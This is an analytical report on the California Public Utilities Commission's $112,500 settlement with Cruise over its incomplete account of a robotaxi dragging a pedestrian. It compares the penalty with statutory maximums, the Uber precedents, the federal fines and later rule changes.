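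These duties had little chance to matter. The collision form and the monthly list applied only to cars operating under a DMV deployment permit, and the DMV had suspended Cruise's permit in October 2023. Cruise never returned to driverless service in California, and General Motors ended its robotaxi business in December 2024, less than six months after Mason's decision. The promise to share copies of federal crash reports could still have covered cars with safety drivers, which Cruise was still allowed to test. The promise to share its answers to the DMV was useful only while Cruise was trying to get its permits back.

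Mason could not have been expected to foresee this. When he approved the deal, Cruise had recently resumed operations in Houston, and SFist cited a TechCrunch report that the settlement put the company in a position to restart in California. Cruise said it was "gratified" by the outcome and pointed to improvements in its leadership, processes and culture. Still, the settlement had a weakness from the start, because the commission had learned from the crash that it needed better information about driverless cars, and it secured that information from the one major operator that was not carrying passengers in the state.

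### New rules for every operator

On 7 November 2024, in the same docket as the Cruise case, the commission adopted Decision 24-11-002, which set new reporting requirements for autonomous-vehicle companies in general. Driverless travel was growing quickly, and the commission noted that companies had reported more than two million driverless miles in the three months ending in May 2024. It cited this growth, and the new problems that came with it, as evidence that it needed a "proactive and flexible regulatory approach".

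The two sets of requirements differ most in whom they bind and how easily they can change. Cruise's terms were a fixed list it had written for itself. The November decision applied to the whole industry, which had five autonomous-vehicle permits that June by the commission's count. The CPUC (2024) said it would update the requirements as the industry evolved and that its staff could adapt them as necessary. If staff find that companies are leaving stranded cars out of their reports because nobody had to retrieve them, they can therefore try to close the gap for every operator without first bringing a penalty case.

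Letting staff adapt the requirement also gives outsiders less certainty than the firm video standard San Francisco had asked for. The commission continued to leave vehicle safety to the DMV. The woman at 5th and Market was not a passenger, so the commission still depended largely on the DMV to judge the kind of danger that had injured her. About a month after the decision, General Motors closed the business whose conduct had led to the separate terms, while Waymo continued to carry passengers under the general rules.

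## Whether the penalty was too small

The Drive called the payment "measly" in a headline, and SFist called it "a mere $112,500" and put the word "maximum" in quotation marks. According to Claims Journal, the commission said this was the most it could charge. That is true under only one of the statutes the commission had cited, and only if Cruise committed no more than one offense a day.

### Testing the maximum

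The California Public Utilities Commission's December 2023 order listed three provisions under which Cruise might have to pay a penalty. Related sections make each day of a continuing violation a separate offense, so whichever rate applies is multiplied by the 15 days.

| Provision | Applies to | Rate per offense | Total for 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5411 | Charter-party carriers | $1,000 to $5,000 | $15,000 to $75,000 |
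| Section 5378(b) | Holders of charter-party permits | Up to $7,500 | Up to $112,500 |
| Section 2107 | Public utilities | $500 to $100,000 | $7,500 to $1.5 million |

Cruise's opening offer of $75,000 equals the top of the Section 5411 range, although Cruise did not explain the figure in the offer. The top of the Section 2107 range equals the potential penalty that Fortune reported in 2023.

Section 5378(b) allows a penalty "as an alternative to" canceling, revoking or suspending a permit, so the $112,500 penalty was not the harshest sanction available. The order noted that the commission could still suspend or revoke Cruise's charter-party permit on its own, even if the DMV gave the company its permits back.

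Section 2107 created two obstacles to the larger sum. It applies only to a "public utility", and only where "a penalty has not otherwise been provided". Judge Mason had addressed much of this in an earlier case against Uber, in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Presiding Officer's Decision of ALJ Mason* (2020). The commission had written in 1997 that charter-party carriers were not public utilities, and the legislature had given them their own penalty provisions. In 2019 the commission called Section 5378(b) the "most appropriate basis" for penalizing such a carrier through an order to show cause, and deleted its earlier discussion of Section 2107 from a decision against an Uber subsidiary.

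Mason nevertheless thought the question was still open for Uber. In several price-fixing lawsuits, Uber had accepted that it was a public utility corporation to claim an exemption from the law it was accused of breaking. He also thought ride-hailing had grown far beyond the small limousine businesses that charter-party rules traditionally covered. Neither point adds much to the case against Cruise, which had sold driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours for less than three months.

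The best evidence for using Section 2107 against Cruise is that the commission raised it twice, in the order and in its January 2024 ruling. But neither document explains why a charter-party carrier would count as a public utility, and the order describes the penalties for charter-party carriers as "separate". The commission seems to have wanted to preserve the option of using Section 2107. Its eventual reading was probably right, because even if Cruise had been a public utility, Section 5378(b) already provided a penalty.

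The commission treated Section 5378(b) as the governing statute when it called $112,500 the maximum penalty. It need not do so in later cases, because under its rules, approving a settlement ordinarily sets no precedent on the issues in dispute.

The commission has since made this question less clear. Its *Resolution ALJ-487* concerns Mexicoach, a charter-party carrier that runs buses and shuttles in California and Mexico. In it, the commission cited Section 2107 as its authority to issue penalties and repeated that the section applies to "any public utility", but did not explain why that included Mexicoach. All five commissioners approved the resolution on 26 February 2026, according to the commission.

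The Mexicoach case is weak support for a $1.5 million penalty against Cruise. Nobody contested the point there, because Mexicoach and the commission's staff had already agreed to cut a $20,000 penalty to $7,500. The $7,500 also fits Section 2107 badly, because the 58 counts that remained after staff dropped some of the allegations would have come to $29,000 at the statutory minimum of $500 each.

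### Counting the offenses

Even under Section 5378(b), the maximum penalty depended on which offenses the commission counted. It counted the days on which Cruise withheld information but added nothing for the blog post, which was the subject of a separate charge. Counting the post as one more offense would have raised the maximum only to $120,000. The commission had also accused Cruise of breaking two rules, Rule 1.1 and Ordering Paragraph 7(g), by the same omission. Counting two offenses a day would have raised the maximum to $225,000.

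Mason had counted violations far more aggressively in the Uber case, which was part of the same docket. In December 2019 Uber published a safety report listing 5,981 claims of sexual assault and harassment in the United States over two years. Mason ordered it to identify who wrote the report and give details of each incident in California. Uber objected that disclosure would harm victims and invade its employees' privacy. It still refused after he let it file the incident details under seal.

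Mason treated each missing piece of information as an offense, so an employee's name, job title, contact details and responsibilities counted as four. He found 16 offenses under his original ruling, six about the report's authors and ten about the incidents. He then counted the same ten incident items again, because Uber had also disobeyed the ruling that let it file them under seal. At $7,500 per offense per day for 303 days, the penalty for the 26 offenses was $59,085,000.

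If he had applied this method to Cruise, he might have counted the second movement, the dragging, the distance and the speed as separate omissions, which would have raised the maximum to $450,000. The comparison is strained, since Uber had refused to answer specific written questions, while Cruise had given an incomplete account by telephone. Still, it shows how much the maximum depended on discretion in counting violations. The commission could have sought several times as much from Cruise without relying on Section 2107, though a larger count would have been easier to challenge on appeal.

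### What Uber paid in the end

Uber appealed in January 2021, arguing among other things that the penalty was unconstitutionally excessive, and settled that July. Under the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting the Settlement Agreement* (2021), a proposed decision by Commissioner Shiroma, Uber would pay a $150,000 fine, $5 million into a state fund for victims of violence, and $4 million toward preventing violence in the passenger-carrier industry. The proposal would also withdraw the $59 million decision.

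The Uber case only partly supports critics of the Cruise settlement. Uber's fine, after ten months of open refusal, was just a third larger than Cruise's. Shiroma acknowledged that a higher fine could be justified, but did not want to undo months of negotiation. The larger difference is that Uber also paid $9 million toward safety, while Cruise paid nothing comparable.

The way Uber reached its deal may help explain the difference. Mason let Uber enter mediation and directed the commission's enforcement staff to take part. A national organization for survivors of sexual violence also joined. Three years later, he refused Cruise mediation because the company had nobody to negotiate with. The Uber case suggests that he could have ordered staff to participate. Staff negotiating against Cruise might have asked for safety funding or the video standards that San Francisco wanted.

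Uber's conduct was also different in kind. It openly refused to comply and gave its reasons. That directly challenged the commission's authority, and the commission could not function if companies could choose which orders to obey. But the commission knew what information Uber was withholding and could try to obtain it. Cruise left the dragging out of its account, so the commission's staff did not know there was anything to demand.

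A daily penalty works better against a company that refuses to comply than against one that hides information. Uber's total grew for as long as it refused, which gave it a reason to comply. When a company has hidden something, the penalty depends on how soon someone finds out. Cruise's total stayed low partly because other agencies had the recording and the commission's staff had asked for video within three days. This is backward if the aim is to discourage concealment, because the omissions that are hardest to detect need the largest penalties.

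### The commission's five factors

Since a 1998 ruling, Decision 98-12-075, the commission has set penalties by weighing the severity of the offense, the company's conduct, its financial resources, the totality of the circumstances and precedent. These factors help it choose an amount within the legal limits but cannot raise them.

The commission considers violations that cause physical harm the most severe, followed closely by those that threaten it. Cruise's omission kept the commission from assessing a continuing risk while Cruise's driverless cars went on carrying passengers, though it did not injure the pedestrian, because it came after the crash. The commission also treats reporting violations as serious regardless of their effect on the public.

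Cruise's conduct is more mixed. The commission expects companies to report violations promptly, and it considers how far management was involved. Many people at Cruise knew about the dragging, but the company did not mention it at the 18 October meeting. In its favor, Cruise later paid for an investigation, published embarrassing findings and parted with senior staff. Those steps deserve some credit, but less than if Cruise had taken them before the DMV suspended its permits.

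Of the factors the commission considers, financial resources most clearly support the critics. The commission wants penalties large enough to deter, and in earlier cases it had considered parent companies' finances. In June 2024, the month of the settlement, General Motors said it would put another $850 million into Cruise. The penalty was about 0.013 percent of that, and about 1.4 percent of the $8 million that SFist reported Cruise paid the injured woman. Even a $1.5 million penalty, under the statute with larger penalties, would have been less than 0.2 percent of the new funding and would hardly have strained Cruise's budget.

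The wider circumstances count against Cruise too, because the commission had just expanded its service and was relying on the company to be candid.

Precedent supports both sides. In January 2016, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (2016) found the Uber subsidiary in contempt and in violation of Rule 1.1 after it left required data out of its annual reports. Mason's later Uber decision put the calculated penalties at more than $7.6 million. The commission modified the 2016 ruling in 2019, but the case shows how quickly a daily penalty can grow when several kinds of data are missing for more than a year.

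Uber was fined much less than Cruise, $50,000, in a case about false information. The case concerned its Uber Black limousine service, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Uber Submitted False Information to Regulators, Used Substandard Limousines, Agency Rules*. The commission found that Uber had not taken due care to check falsified licenses from its subcontractors. Critics called that penalty too low as well. The commission's lawyers had argued that Uber "turned a blind eye" because the service was so profitable, and Uber called the penalty they sought "grossly over-reaching", the article reported.

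Small operators can pay a lot relative to their size. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Draft Resolution TEB-003* (2026), prepared for a meeting on 17 September 2026, proposed a $67,000 settlement with two limousine companies that had admitted using 162 non-compliant vehicles around the Super Bowl. That is about $414 a vehicle, far below the legal maximum, but the total is about 60 percent of what Cruise paid. Both companies were small, and one had only two vehicles under the commission's jurisdiction. They had contacted staff months in advance to try to arrange permission.

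Together, the factors favor the maximum penalty, which the commission imposed under the statute for the number of violations it counted. They also suggest that it should have considered counting more violations.

### The federal penalties

Cruise paid the federal government much more for omitting the dragging from its initial written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A standing order from that agency requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to a civil penalty of $1.5 million, which happens to equal the theoretical maximum under Section 2107.

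Two months later Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco deferred prosecution, meaning it would eventually drop the charge if Cruise kept to the agreement.

The two federal payments came to nearly 18 times the commission's penalty. Part of the gap reflects the stronger evidence and clearer duties in the federal cases. Federal officials had Cruise's written reports, which omitted a fact the company was required to disclose. The commission relied mainly on an analyst's memory of a telephone call and on a broadly worded duty to share information. The criminal case also concerned intent, which the commission did not have to prove. Cruise's admission in that case casts doubt on the Quinn Emanuel investigators' conclusion that the evidence did not establish deliberate deception,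 but it came five months after Mason approved the California settlement, too late to affect the amount.

### Whether Cruise had already suffered enough

Cruise's defenders can reply that the difference between paying $112,500 and $1.5 million looks minor beside the company's other losses. Cruise had already lost its driverless permits in California, its service elsewhere and much of its leadership, and had recalled its cars.

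To discourage concealment, a penalty has to leave a company worse off for hiding a problem than for admitting it. But the DMV had acted partly on how the car drove, so Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had reported honestly on 3 October.

How large that extra cost must be depends on the cost of disclosure and the chance of being caught. Suppose disclosure would cost a company L, and hiding the problem would cost it L plus an additional penalty M if it were caught. If the chance of being caught is p, hiding is cheaper on average whenever M is less than L × (1 − p) / p. With a 90 percent chance of being caught, an additional penalty of $112,500 deters concealment only if disclosure would cost less than about $1 million. A penalty of $1.5 million raises that limit to $13.5 million. Losing permission to operate in San Francisco could easily cost a robotaxi company more than $13.5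 million.

But M includes more than the fine. Some of Cruise's other losses came from the concealment itself, including much of the distrust among regulators and probably some of the departures. The best part of the defense is that executives who watched colleagues lose their jobs have a strong personal reason to be candid, perhaps stronger than any fine on the company.

But those consequences follow only if someone discovers the omission. Discovery was very likely after the 5th and Market crash, given the injuries, the rescue and the number of agencies involved. A near miss with no injury and no witnesses would be much easier to hide. The commission cannot count on public outrage in such a case, so its own penalties and its access to recordings matter more.

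### Penalty powers since 2025

California has since been revising its robotaxi rules, but mostly in areas other than penalties. The commission opened a new rulemaking in August 2025 and aimed to complete it within 18 months. The draft that launched it, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules*, lists issues such as airport service, unaccompanied children and privately owned driverless cars, but not the size of penalties.

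The draft does address an issue left unresolved by the Cruise case, which is what should happen after the DMV restores a suspended permit. The commission's rules set out no clear process for restoring its own authorization. The commission asked whether its staff could approve a company's return or whether the commissioners should decide, and what the company should have to submit. A demanding process could matter more to an operator than a fine, since the operator loses business each week it waits.

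In rules it first proposed in April 2025, the DMV sought more flexible sanctions, including measures short of full suspension, such as limits on a company's fleet or operating area. Since July 2026, a state law has also let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV. Both changes concern how the cars drive more than what companies tell the commission.

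The commission cannot raise the $7,500 limit through rulemaking because the legislature set it by statute. But it could list the facts a company must report after a crash, including any movement after the first impact. This would make it easier to charge each omission as a separate offense.
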